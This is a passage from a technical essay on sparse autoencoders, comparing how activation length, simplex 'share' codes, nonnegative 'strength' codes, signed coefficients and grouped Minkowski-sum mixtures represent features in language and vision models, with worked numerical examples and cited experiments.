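where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and g is a learned vector that is the same for every token. The activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same direction, so RMSNorm turns both into √2 · (0.6, 0.8) ⊙ g. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first. It gives (−1, 1) for (3, 4), for (30, 40) and for (13, 14), before a learned scale and shift. Either way, the sublayer receives no direct information about the activation's overall length.

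Length still matters when a sublayer's input is normalized, because normalization changes only the copy that enters the sublayer, and the output is added to the original vector. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that the same update turns a short vector much more than a long one. Adding (0, 3) to (4, 0) rotates that vector by 37 degrees, while adding (0, 3) to (40, 0) rotates it by only 4 degrees. The two vectors are identical after normalization, so the sublayer can't produce a larger update for the longer one. The length of a token's vector therefore affects how easily later layers can change its direction.

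### Normalizing the inputs of an SAE

An SAE can also lose an activation's length before it computes any code. Per-token normalization divides each activation by its own length, so activations of lengths 10 and 100 both end up with length 1. Dataset-wide normalization divides every activation by the same number, which keeps the ratio between their lengths. If that number is 50, the lengths become 0.2 and 2.

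In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues normalize each token's activation by subtracting the average of its entries and scaling the result to length one. They do this both before applying the SAE and before measuring the error. Putting a reconstruction back into the network then requires the original activation's average and length.

Several later SAEs preserve differences in length between activations. Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's SAEs scale all activations by a common factor, and the TopK SAEs in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) normalize them with a mean and standard deviation estimated once from 50,000 activations. Activations with large magnitude then dominate training, because a 10% error adds 1 to the squared error for an activation of length 10 and 100 for one of length 100.

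Scaling each token's activation to unit length does not make its nonnegative coefficients sum to one. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length one, but their coefficients sum to 1 and 1.4.

In an ordinary SAE, the score that decides whether an atom becomes active is proportional to the activation's length. Naihin and Stambler made it proportional to ‖x‖ᵃ instead and learned the exponent a during training, while still requiring the decoder to rebuild the activation at full length. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary score, and an exponent of 0 makes the score independent of length. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the exponent rose from 0 to about 0.26. At that value, a token 16 times as long gets a score only about twice as high. Fixing the exponent at 0 made training collapse, because the decoder had no source for the length other than the code.

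SAEs trained with the new score and the ordinary score both explained about 77% of the variance. When Naihin and Stambler predicted labels in eight text classification tasks from a single SAE feature, average accuracy was 66.7% with the ordinary score and 80.8% with the new one. Most features of the ordinary SAE had no counterpart in the new SAE, and 86% of the unmatched features' activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms. The unmatched features may track something that the eight tasks don't measure, but they took up places in the dictionary that other features could have used. The ordinary score did better on sentiment, by 3.5 points over a variant with a separate exponent for each feature, and in deep layers of some LayerNorm models.

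### Evidence on activation length

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether length carries information about particular concepts. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Each probe received the raw activation, the activation scaled to length one, or the length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy with raw and unit-length activations differed by less than one percentage point. On sentiment in short film reviews, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with raw activations, 92.4% with unit-length activations and 53.4% with length alone. Across all combinations, probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

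Gemma 2 9B is the hardest test in this group because its activation lengths at the last prompt token vary by 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9% for the Llama and Qwen models. Scaling to length one therefore changes its activations far more, but its probes lost at most 0.9 points as a result.

A probe shows what a classifier can read from an activation, which may differ from what the network uses. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, therefore changed the activations and watched the output. They worked with Pythia 410M, a LayerNorm model, and changed every token at layers 8 to 15. One change rotated the activation in a random direction without altering its length, and the other made it longer or shorter without turning it. Both moved the activation by the same distance, which matters because a large rotation would otherwise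 be compared with a small stretch. Typical lengths at these layers are 15 to 25. A move of 5 units had these effects:

| Change | Increase in next-token loss | Subject-verb agreement accuracy (normally 89.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 3.76 | 87.9% |
| Length | 0.70 | 69.1% |

Rotating an activation vector raised the loss over five times as much as changing its length did, and about 43 times as much at a distance of 1 unit. But on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", changing the length did more damage than rotation, lowering accuracy by 20 points. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have missed this. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. They report a correlation of 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variance in length and is at best a small part of the explanation.

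Their results do not hold for every model. Rotation again did more damage to the loss in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, but in TinyLlama 1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, changing the length did about five times more damage than rotation for small moves. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalization may be responsible, but a result from Qwen3-8B, which also uses RMSNorm, suggests otherwise. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens in that model, and swapping directions changed its predictions 219 times as much. This figure overstates how much more direction matters than length, because the two swaps move activations by different distances. Swapping the directions of two perpendicular activations of length 20 moves each by 28 units, while swapping lengths of 20 and 22 moves each by 2.

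Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, also concludes that direction drives behaviour, based on 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Together, these studies make it likely that many concepts in language models are preserved when activation length is discarded, but they don't support a general rule that length is noise.

Vision models provide stronger evidence that discarding magnitude can hurt performance. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) compared VMamba and MambaOut, two image models with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (81.3% and 81.5%). They scaled the final activation of each image patch to length one and used the model's own classifier to classify the image from a single patch. Average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut. They also fed unit-length activations to the part of the network that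 labels every pixel. On the ADE20K benchmark, VMamba's score fell from 47.9 to 47.5 and MambaOut's from 47.1 to 41.5.

MambaOut and VMamba use long activations differently. In MambaOut, long activations lie mostly on the main object, and the 5% of patches with the longest activations predict the class better than larger selections do. In VMamba, long activations often lie in the background. A researcher could not have predicted this difference from the models' ImageNet accuracy, and so has to test the particular model and task.

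In 2024, Csordás and colleagues described "onion" features in small recurrent networks. These features store a token's position in a sequence by scale rather than by a separate direction. Suppose the same token is stored as (10, 0) in one position and (1, 0) in the next. With a single atom along that axis, both vectors have a share of 1, so the position is lost. A simplex dictionary can keep the position only if it has atoms at both lengths.

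### Evidence on the strength of one feature

Shares keep the ratios within a code. In (4, 1), the first feature is four times as strong as the second, and the shares (0.8, 0.2) show the same ratio. Without the total, however, we can't compare a feature's strength on one token with its strength on another. That loss would not matter if features were simply on or off. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full account of a feature must explain how strongly it fires or show that the strength has no significance.

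In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced every coefficient to be 0 or 1 in both SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Reconstruction error rose, and so did the language model's loss when the binary versions replaced parts of the model. Variation in the coefficients' magnitude therefore carries information the network uses.

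Much of that information may be hard for people to interpret. Quirke and colleagues show an ordinary feature that fires in Python documentation strings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but in unrelated contexts when it is weaker. When a language model had to predict where features fire from written descriptions, binary features scored better on average, but ordinary features did slightly better once the scores were weighted by how often features fire. Some binary features fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from weak activations had moved into these frequent features, which are hard to interpret.

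Knowing whether a feature is on or off can be enough to pick out a labelled concept. In a single language model with 135 million parameters, binary transcoders gave better classifiers than ordinary transcoders at three of the four layers tested. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that matching image features to concept labels works better with on/off values than with activation strengths. However, the labels in that test are also yes or no, so tracking the degree of a concept doesn't improve a feature's score.

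The 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers tried a similar replacement in models trained to have few nonzero weights. Restricting each internal unit to two values often preserved task performance, though the results were very noisy. Those units are not SAE features, and none of these experiments tests whether a feature's strength follows a graded property of the text, such as how angry a sentence is. Other uses depend on graded values. *PhysSAE* studies networks that solve physics equations and plots each coefficient over space and time to map where its atom is present. On/off coefficients would still show those regions but would lose the variation in strength within them.

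### Testing it on one's own model

A researcher with a trained orthant SAE can measure what the total contributes without training anything new. For each token in a held-out set, split the code into T and p, and replace T with a constant c that is the same for all tokens. The constant with the smallest squared error is

c = (sum of (x − b_d)·Dp over all tokens) / (sum of ‖Dp‖² over all tokens)

The next step is to insert b_d + c·Dp in place of the activation and record the next-token loss. The right baseline is the loss with b_d + T·Dp inserted, rather than the untouched model's loss, because the SAE's reconstruction error already raises the loss.

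Squared error alone can mislead. Suppose three activations lie along one unit-length atom with totals 2, 5 and 50, and b_d is zero. The best constant total is 19, which gives a squared error of 17² + 14² + 31² = 1,446, or 57% of the activations' summed squared length. Yet all three directions are unchanged, so a sublayer behind RMSNorm receives the same input. With a nonzero bias, the directions would also change, and the loss could rise much more.

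Two further replacements separate the total from the other kinds of magnitude:

| What to remove | Replacement | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Activation length | Scale every activation to the average length | Its direction |
| Total of the code | Use the constant c for every token | The shares |
| Variation in each feature's strength | Set each nonzero coefficient to that feature's average when active | Which features are active |

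It is best to run all three with and without the first token of each text, since a few very long activations can determine c. The test should also measure the task that the SAE is meant to explain, as well as the average loss. In Pythia, changing the length harmed subject-verb agreement much more than one would expect from its effect on the loss.

If removing the total barely changes either measure, shares alone are adequate for that layer and task. If removing it worsens the results substantially, the simplest fix is to store the total with the shares. Training a simplex dictionary with atoms of several lengths may recover some of what was lost, but it spreads a feature's strength over several atoms.

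## Reading coefficients as strengths or as shares

Suppose the atom for legal language has a coefficient of 0.3 in some activation. Read as a strength, the coefficient means the activation contains 0.3 units of that atom, whatever else it contains. Read as a share, it means the atom makes up 30% of a mixture, so other atoms must make up the remaining 70%.

### What each rule asserts

Under the orthant rule, each coefficient can change without changing the others. Raising z₁ by 0.1 moves the reconstruction by 0.1·d₁ and leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) states the underlying assumption that each activation arises as a sparse linear combination of latent variables, the concepts.

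Under the simplex rule, a share can grow only if others shrink, so every change involves at least two atoms. For example, moving 0.1 from atom 2 to atom 1 changes the reconstruction by 0.1·(d₁ − d₂). A larger share may mean that a concept has become stronger, or only that the other concepts have become weaker.

Strengths suit activations in which many unrelated features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis supposes. A token can be French, legal and part of a date at once, and being part of a date doesn't make it less French. The orthant rule allows any pattern of co-occurrence and doesn't assume that features are statistically independent, so a researcher can use the codes to find out whether legal language and dates tend to appear together.

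Shares make sense when there is a real whole to divide. Topic models, which are statistical models of text, treat each word as coming from one topic, so they can describe a document as, say, 70% sport and 30% finance. Doubling the document's length doubles the number of words from each topic but leaves the proportions the same. Shares also suit competing hypotheses. After "She walked to the bank", a language model might assign a probability of 0.4 to the riverside and 0.6 to the financial institution. If its activation were the average of two vectors with those weights, the coefficients would be probabilities, and a later mention of a cashier would raise the second coefficient and lower the first.

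Mutually exclusive categories are the simplest case, because one share is 1 and the rest are 0. Hindupur and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only concepts of this kind. Their good results with SpaDE are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on text in which dozens of features overlap.

### Ten independent features

Suppose a layer encodes ten features along linearly independent directions v₁, …, v₁₀, and any combination of the features can be present. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible activations, including the zero vector.

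With nonnegative coefficients, ten atoms are enough. Each atom is one feature's direction, and its coefficient is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Fewer than ten atoms can't work, because the activations span ten dimensions.

With the same ten atoms, a simplex code can rebuild only the activations with exactly one feature. The zero-atom construction solves this by making every atom ten times longer, so each present feature has a share of 0.1 and the zero atom takes the rest. If a fourth feature joins three others, its 0.1 comes from the zero atom and the other three shares stay the same.

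Archetypal analysis does not allow these longer atoms, because its atoms must be weighted averages of data points and 10v₁ lies far outside the data. This raises the number of atoms to 1,024, one for each activation. Along v₁, …, v₁₀, every activation has coordinates of 0 or 1, and every permitted atom has coordinates between 0 and 1. A weighted average of such atoms has a first coordinate of 1 only if every atom with a positive share has a first coordinate of 1. The same holds for 0 and for the other nine coordinates, so any atom that helps to rebuild an activation must equal that activation.

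| Rule | Atoms needed | Code when features 1, 2 and 3 are present |
|---|---|---|
| Orthant | 10 | 1 for each of the three features |
| Simplex, atoms anywhere | 11 | 0.1 for each of the three features, 0.7 for the zero atom |
| Simplex, atoms inside the hull of the data | 1,024 | 1 for the atom v₁ + v₂ + v₃ |

In the last row, each atom stands for a combination of features, and someone has to work out which ones. Sparsity reduces the number of atoms needed, but still leaves far more atoms than features. If at most three of the ten features ever occur together, there are 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 possible activations, and each needs its own atom. These counts are for exact reconstruction, and a dictionary that tolerates some error can be smaller.

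If exactly one of the ten features is present each time, the simplex rule has no disadvantage. Ten atoms inside the hull can reconstruct every activation, and each code directly shows which feature is present.

### Word senses

Hindupur and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for shares. They cite a theorem about words with several meanings as showing that representations are convex combinations of concepts, that is, weighted averages. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which give each word a single vector for a whole corpus. The theorem, Theorem 2 in the version published in 2018, concerns a word whose two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times. The word's vector is approximately

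f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors that the two senses would have as separate words. If "tie" means clothing 300 times and a drawn match 100 times, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. They sum to one because they are proportions of the word's occurrences.

A language model's activation belongs to one occurrence of a word in its context, so it is not an average over occurrences. In "he loosened his tie", the word refers to clothing, and how often "tie" means a drawn match elsewhere in the corpus is no reason to give that sense a 25% share. The theorem also describes only how the senses of one word combine, while an activation may encode grammar, topic and position as well.

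Even for word embeddings, the evidence for a sum of one is mixed. In the 2016 version, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words and trained a vector for each. The new vectors lay close to the plane of the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. The more frequent word had a coefficient of about 1, and the rarer word's coefficient fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. The two coefficients therefore sum to more than one whenever the rarer word's coefficient is clearly positive. Because the logarithm changes slowly, a rare sense also keeps more weight than it would if weight were proportional to frequency.

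### Correlations forced by the fixed sum

A researcher who wants to know which features go together may correlate their coefficients. With shares, the fixed sum settles part of the answer before anyone looks at the data. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so for any share pᵢ

cov(pᵢ, p₁) + … + cov(pᵢ, p_s) = cov(pᵢ, 1) = 0

One term on the left is the covariance of pᵢ with itself, which is its variance. The other terms must therefore sum to minus that variance, so any share that varies has a negative covariance with at least one other share.

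Suppose the strengths of s features are independent and identically distributed, and we divide each code by its total. The resulting shares sum to one, so by symmetry the correlation between any two is −1/(s − 1). For three features this is −0.5, even though the strengths are independent. For example, when the strengths change from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2), the shares change from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The second feature's share falls by a quarter, although its strength hasn't changed.

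The false correlation can also be positive. The strengths (2, 1, 1) and (6, 1, 1) give the shares (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). The second and third features have the same strength in both cases, but their shares fall together. According to *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023), Pearson warned in 1897 that a sum-to-one constraint can produce spurious correlations.

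In a large dictionary the average effect is tiny. With 4,096 identically distributed atoms, −1/(s − 1) is about −0.0002. But most atoms are inactive on any given token, and a researcher usually wants to compare atoms that are active together. If exactly k atoms are active on each token and their strengths are independent and identically distributed, the shares of two active atoms have a correlation of −1/(k − 1), however many atoms the dictionary has. This is −0.25 for five active atoms and −0.02 for fifty.

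The effect also persists when a few features account for most of the total. *Large Covariance Estimation for Compositional Data via Composition-Adjusted Thresholding* (2016) simulated independent features and found many outlying correlations among their raw shares, some strong enough to be mistaken for real ones even with a threshold close to 1. The problem seemed to get worse when the features' average sizes differed more.

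A zero atom can absorb the forced correlation. In the example with ten features and eleven atoms, the ten features' shares remain uncorrelated, and all the negative covariance is between each feature and the zero atom. A researcher can then leave the zero atom out of the analysis.

TopK codes have a weaker constraint of the same kind. Their strengths have no fixed total, but if every code has exactly k active atoms, the on/off values always sum to k, so one atom can become active only if another becomes inactive. If all atoms are active equally often, the average correlation between on/off values is again −1/(s − 1), which is negligible in a dictionary of normal size.

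### Ratios and log-ratios

Compositional data analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with proportions. Its standard remedy comes from John Aitchison, who proposed in 1982 to analyse ratios between parts in place of the parts themselves. The log-ratio of two shares, as *Compositional data analysis* (2021) defines it, is

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = log pᵢ − log pⱼ

Ratios don't depend on what else is in the mixture. When the strengths change from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2), the ratio of the second feature to the third stays 1. Correlations between raw shares can change with the other components. *Compositional data analysis* gives the example of national budgets, where the correlation between the health and education percentages changes when the table includes more budget items.

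*A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) treats a composition and any positive multiple of it as carrying the same relative information, because they have the same ratios. Someone interested in proportions can therefore take the ratios from an ordinary SAE's code, without needing a simplex dictionary. The SAE also provides the strengths, which are better for checking whether two features vary together.

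Log-ratios can also produce false correlations. For three independent features whose logarithms have the same variance, log(p₁/p₃) and log(p₂/p₃) have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain log p₃. The centred log-ratio, a common variant, subtracts the average of all the logarithms from each one. Its values always sum to zero, so the earlier argument applies, and three such features again have correlations of −0.5. This variant works much better with many features. *Large Covariance Estimation* shows that for independent features whose logarithms have variance 1, the largest error in any covariance is 1 divided by the number of features. Unequal average sizes aren't a problem as they are for raw shares, since multiplying a feature by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm.

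The main obstacle to using log-ratios on SAE codes is that zero has no logarithm. Some SAEs keep only 50 coefficients out of tens of thousands, so most pairs of atoms have no log-ratio on most tokens. Statisticians often replace zeros with a small number, but *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) warns that the conclusions can depend heavily on the number chosen. For shares of 0.5 and 0, replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a log-ratio of 6.2, while replacing it with 0.000001 gives 13.1. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) rejects replacement when there are many zeros, especially structural zeros like those sparse codes are meant to contain, where the part is absent rather than too small to measure.

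Some methods avoid the logarithm. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) proposes one that can handle zeros, although its results may change slightly when parts are added or removed. For sparse codes, it is simpler to use on/off values to see whether two atoms are active on the same tokens, and log-ratios to see how their proportions vary on the tokens where both are active.

### Whether coefficients should be able to be negative

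Both rules forbid negative coefficients. Several recent papers argue that this is a mistake because a feature with two opposite ends, such as sentiment, then needs two atoms. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, give the example of gender, which splits into a "male" atom and a "female" atom. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that two opposite atoms are the best nonnegative code in the simplest case, an SAE whose input is a single number, positive or negative.

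A simplex code also needs two atoms here, but it makes a neutral sentence look half negative and half positive. With simplex atoms at −5 and 5 on a line, the activation 3 has shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and the activation 0 has shares of 0.5 and 0.5. With orthant atoms at −1 and 1, the sparsest codes for the same activations are (0, 3) and (0, 0), and the second correctly shows that neither sentiment is present. Allowing negative shares would not fix the simplex code, because shares of 120% and −20% are not parts of a whole.

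Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. One of its atoms had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word. On four language models, AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. Across six benchmark tasks and eight model layers, it had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven.

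Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, got a different result with 4,096 atoms and 40 active coefficients:

| Data | Squared error with TopK | Squared error with AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, true coefficients of both signs | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |

AbsTopK was much better than TopK when the true coefficients had both signs and slightly worse on real activations. The worse result does not prove that real features have only one direction, because every TopK code is also a permitted AbsTopK code, so with the same dictionary the best AbsTopK code cannot have a higher error. The higher errors must come from how the encoder and dictionary were trained. Nelson and colleagues suspect that differences in training procedure explain their disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. However, AbsTopK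 dictionaries were more similar across training runs.

Signs also make a coefficient of zero ambiguous, since it can mean that a concept is absent or mark the midpoint between two opposites. One benchmark task sets selected coefficients to zero to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. Zhu and colleagues found AbsTopK better at this in all eight layers, while Nelson and colleagues found it worse, with a score of 0.330 against 0.381 for TopK. The latter suggest that the task may favour TopK, where zero clearly means that a concept is absent.

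*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) used a blinded audit of an SAE with signed coefficients to test whether the two sides of an atom have opposite meanings, which would let one label cover both. Depending on the model and the place within it, between 3.9% and 76.7% of atoms were active often enough on both sides to measure each side separately, but the audit found few atoms whose two sides had nameable opposite meanings. Many signed atoms may therefore hold two unrelated features that happen to lie in roughly opposite directions, and would each need two labels.

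Signed atoms save space. Wieciech and colleagues used 16,384 of them to match or come close to the reconstruction quality of a nonnegative SAE with 32,768 atoms. Part of the nonnegative SAE's size was wasted, because many more of its atoms never became active. The expected saving from using one signed atom for two opposite features is smaller. If a fraction q of features comes in exact opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs 1 − q/2 times as many atoms as a nonnegative one, so it saves only 5% when q = 10%.

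Word embeddings provide some older evidence for nonnegative coefficients. Arora and colleagues wrote each word vector as a combination of at most five atoms out of about 2,000, with no restriction on sign, and the nonzero coefficients were almost always positive. They reasoned that the topics in which a word occurs describe it better than the topics in which it does not.

Nonnegative coefficients thus seem the better default for labelling features in general. They require an extra atom for each two-ended feature, but a researcher can find likely pairs by looking for atoms with cosine similarity close to −1. Signed coefficients are more attractive for moving a model both ways along one axis, because Wieciech and colleagues found that a single signed atom could do this but a pair of opposite nonnegative atoms could not.

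## Using several mixtures in place of one

The simplex rule makes all of an activation's coefficients share a single total, which is awkward when the activation encodes several unrelated facts. A patch of an image may show something between a rabbit and a hare, lie near the left edge and belong to the foreground. A larger share for "left edge" then leaves less for everything else, including "rabbit", although an animal's position has nothing to do with its species. An intermediate rule gives each kind of fact, such as species or position, its own total.

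### One total per group

The rule divides the atoms into groups. Within each active group, the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, so the group contributes a weighted average of its atoms. The reconstruction is the sum of these averages.

Adding every point of one set to every point of another gives the Minkowski sum of the two sets:

P ⊕ Q = { p + q : p ∈ P, q ∈ Q }

A group's mixture can be any point in the convex hull of its atoms, so when all groups are active, the possible reconstructions are the Minkowski sum of the hulls. Suppose one group has the atoms (0, 0) and (3, 0), and another has (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their hulls are a horizontal and a vertical segment, whose Minkowski sum is a rectangle 3 wide and 1 high. One corner of this rectangle is the activation (3, 1), which no single mixture of (3, 0) and (0, 1) could reconstruct.

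The coefficients in each active group sum to one, so the code's total equals the number of active groups. The total is 2 everywhere in the rectangle, so it still doesn't measure an activation's magnitude. A coefficient of 0.3 means 30% of one group's mixture. Raising one share in a group still lowers the combined share of the rest, but it doesn't affect other groups.

The simplex and orthant rules are close to the extremes of this one. Putting every atom in a single group gives the simplex rule. If each atom is instead in its own group with only a zero atom, its share can take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other atoms. This is the orthant rule with an upper limit on each strength.

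For the ten independent on/off features of the earlier example, the rule needs 20 atoms, two for each feature (a direction vᵢ and a zero atom). This is more than the 10 atoms of the orthant rule or the 11 of a simplex code with long atoms, but all 20 lie inside the data. Each vᵢ is the activation with only feature i present, and the zero vector is the activation with no features present. A single mixture needed 1,024 atoms when they had to lie inside the hull of the data. If groups can also switch off completely, ten groups of one atom each are enough.

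### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that the image model DINOv2 represents patches in this way. Their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis concerns the set X of activations at one layer. It assumes a dictionary with many more archetypes than the activation has entries, divided into m groups that they call tiles. If Pᵢ is the convex hull of tile i, the hypothesis has two conditions:

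1. X = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ P_m.
2. Each activation is a sum of mixtures from a small set S of active tiles, with far fewer than m members.

Their example is a token for a rabbit, which combines three mixtures: one of animals from an animal-category tile, one of left, centre and right from a position tile, and one of foreground and background from a depth tile. The shares might be 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 hare, 0.7 left and 0.3 centre, and 1 foreground, for a total of 3. On this view a concept is a point or a bounded region, so moving an activation towards a concept has a natural end point.

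The two conditions are compatible only if an inactive tile can contribute the zero vector. Take one tile with atoms (1, 0) and (2, 0) and another with atoms (0, 1) and (0, 2). Their Minkowski sum is a square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). An activation that uses only the first tile, such as (1.5, 0), lies outside this square. Fel, Wang and colleagues allow for this in their discussion by describing a union of such sums for different selections of tiles.

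The paper connects the hypothesis to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory that concepts are convex regions in a space of qualities such as colour and weight. It also cites DINOv2's training, in which two output heads each assign probabilities to 128,000 prototypes. The training is weaker support than it looks, because a network can compute such probabilities from an activation that is not itself a mixture of prototypes.

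### Why attention suggests sums of mixtures

The main theoretical argument comes from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. To update one token, an attention head computes a score for each of the m tokens in the image. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights α₁, …, α_m that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector vⱼ from each token, and its output is

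α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m

This is a simplex code with the value vectors as atoms. The model then multiplies the output of each head h by a matrix W_h and adds the results:

y = Σ_h W_h (α_{h,1}v_{h,1} + … + α_{h,m}v_{h,m}) = Σ_h (α_{h,1}W_h v_{h,1} + … + α_{h,m}W_h v_{h,m})

The matrix changes the atoms but not their weights, so with H heads, y is a sum of H mixtures and lies in the Minkowski sum of the convex hulls of the heads' atoms. Fel, Wang and colleagues also prove that the possible outputs fill this Minkowski sum if every head can produce every set of positive weights.

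DINOv2-B, the version they study, doesn't meet that extra condition. Each head computes its scores as inner products between one 64-entry query vector and the key vectors of 261 tokens, so the scores can vary in at most 64 dimensions out of 261. The outputs lie inside the Minkowski sum, but the proof doesn't show that they fill it.

Attention differs from the hypothesis in two other ways. Its value vectors come from the image, so it mixes different atoms for every image, whereas the hypothesis has one dictionary for all images. And every head always contributes a mixture, even though only a few tiles should be active under the hypothesis.

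The argument also covers only the output of attention. Researchers usually decompose the residual stream, which contains the initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. In DINOv2-B, the 12 layers have 12 heads each, so the final residual stream contains 144 mixtures. Each MLP layer adds a bias plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of one neuron. Those values have no fixed total, and in a ReLU network they are never negative, as the orthant rule requires. The architecture therefore gives a reason to expect the residual stream to contain both shares from attention and strengths from the MLP layers.

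### Evidence from DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on final-layer activations for ImageNet pictures. In one test, they connected a pair of tokens by a straight line and by a path that stepped from each token to a near neighbour. The straight lines soon moved away from the other activations, while the stepped paths stayed close to them. The researchers interpreted the stepped paths as movement along the faces of the polytopes, the flat-sided shapes that the archetypes span.

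This result provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis. Paths that step between neighbouring tokens stay close to the data whatever its shape, even if it is a circle. If anything, the straight lines count against condition 1. A Minkowski sum of convex hulls is convex, because the midpoint of two sums is the sum of the midpoints, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The hypothesis could still be true if the tokens are spread thinly through the set or if different images use different tiles, but in either case the test couldn't confirm it.

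Another test used archetypal analysis, which corresponds to the hypothesis with a single tile. With about ten archetypes per image, its reconstruction error was equal to or lower than that of an SAE with 32,000 atoms, 8 of them active per token. This result bears on whether tokens are mixtures, but the test used only one mixture at a time, so it didn't check whether several mixtures add up.

The remaining test looked for groups among the archetypes. For each pair of archetypes, the researchers multiplied the two coefficients at each token and summed the products, then used clustering to sort the resulting table. Bright blocks appeared along its diagonal, while the SAE's coefficients showed no sign of separate blocks. The ICLR 2026 version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* makes such blocks a third condition of the hypothesis.

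Sorting by cluster puts archetypes that occur together side by side, so even random data would show some blocks. A shuffled table, which Fel, Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for the SAE, would show how many to expect. The hypothesis also doesn't always predict bright blocks. Suppose each tile has two archetypes with shares s and 1 − s, with s uniform between 0 and 1. If all tiles are always active and vary independently, the average product is 1/6 for two archetypes in the same tile and 1/4 for two in different tiles, so the blocks on the diagonal are darker than their surroundings. If each tile is active with probability q, independently of the others, the averages become q/6 and q²/4, and the blocks are brighter only when q is below 2/3.

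The researchers themselves describe the three results as "compatible evidence, not proof" and limit them to DINOv2-B.

### Archetypes fitted to one image

The comparison between ten archetypes and 32,000 SAE atoms sounds like a large win for mixtures, but the ten archetypes serve one image and the SAE's atoms serve all of them. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, offer a way to account for this. They count the information needed to describe an activation, including the dictionary, whose cost they divide by the number of tokens it serves. A rough version simply counts the stored numbers per image, with 768 entries per atom, 261 tokens per image and 1.4 million images behind the SAE:

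| Numbers per image | Ten archetypes | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 7,680 | 18 |
| Coefficients | 2,610 | 2,088 |
| Labels saying which atoms are active | 0 | 2,088 |
| Sum | 10,290 | about 4,200 |

By this count, the archetypes use about two and a half times as many numbers as the SAE to reach a similar error. They also have an advantage because they are fit to the same tokens used to measure their error.

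Principal component analysis of the same image would be a fairer baseline. Ten archetypes lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions. The mean and the first nine principal components define the nine-dimensional flat space with the smallest squared error, so they can never do worse than the archetypes. Fel, Wang and colleagues report that a few principal components already explain most of the variation among an image's tokens, so a low error with ten archetypes mostly shows that one image occupies few dimensions. A small gap in error between the archetypes and the nine components would be evidence for mixtures, because that gap is the error added by requiring the coefficients to be nonnegative and sum to one.

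When archetypes exist only for one image, each new image needs new labels. A researcher who wants reusable labels therefore needs a different test, in which archetypes drawn from many images reconstruct the tokens of new images.

### Why the groups are hard to recover

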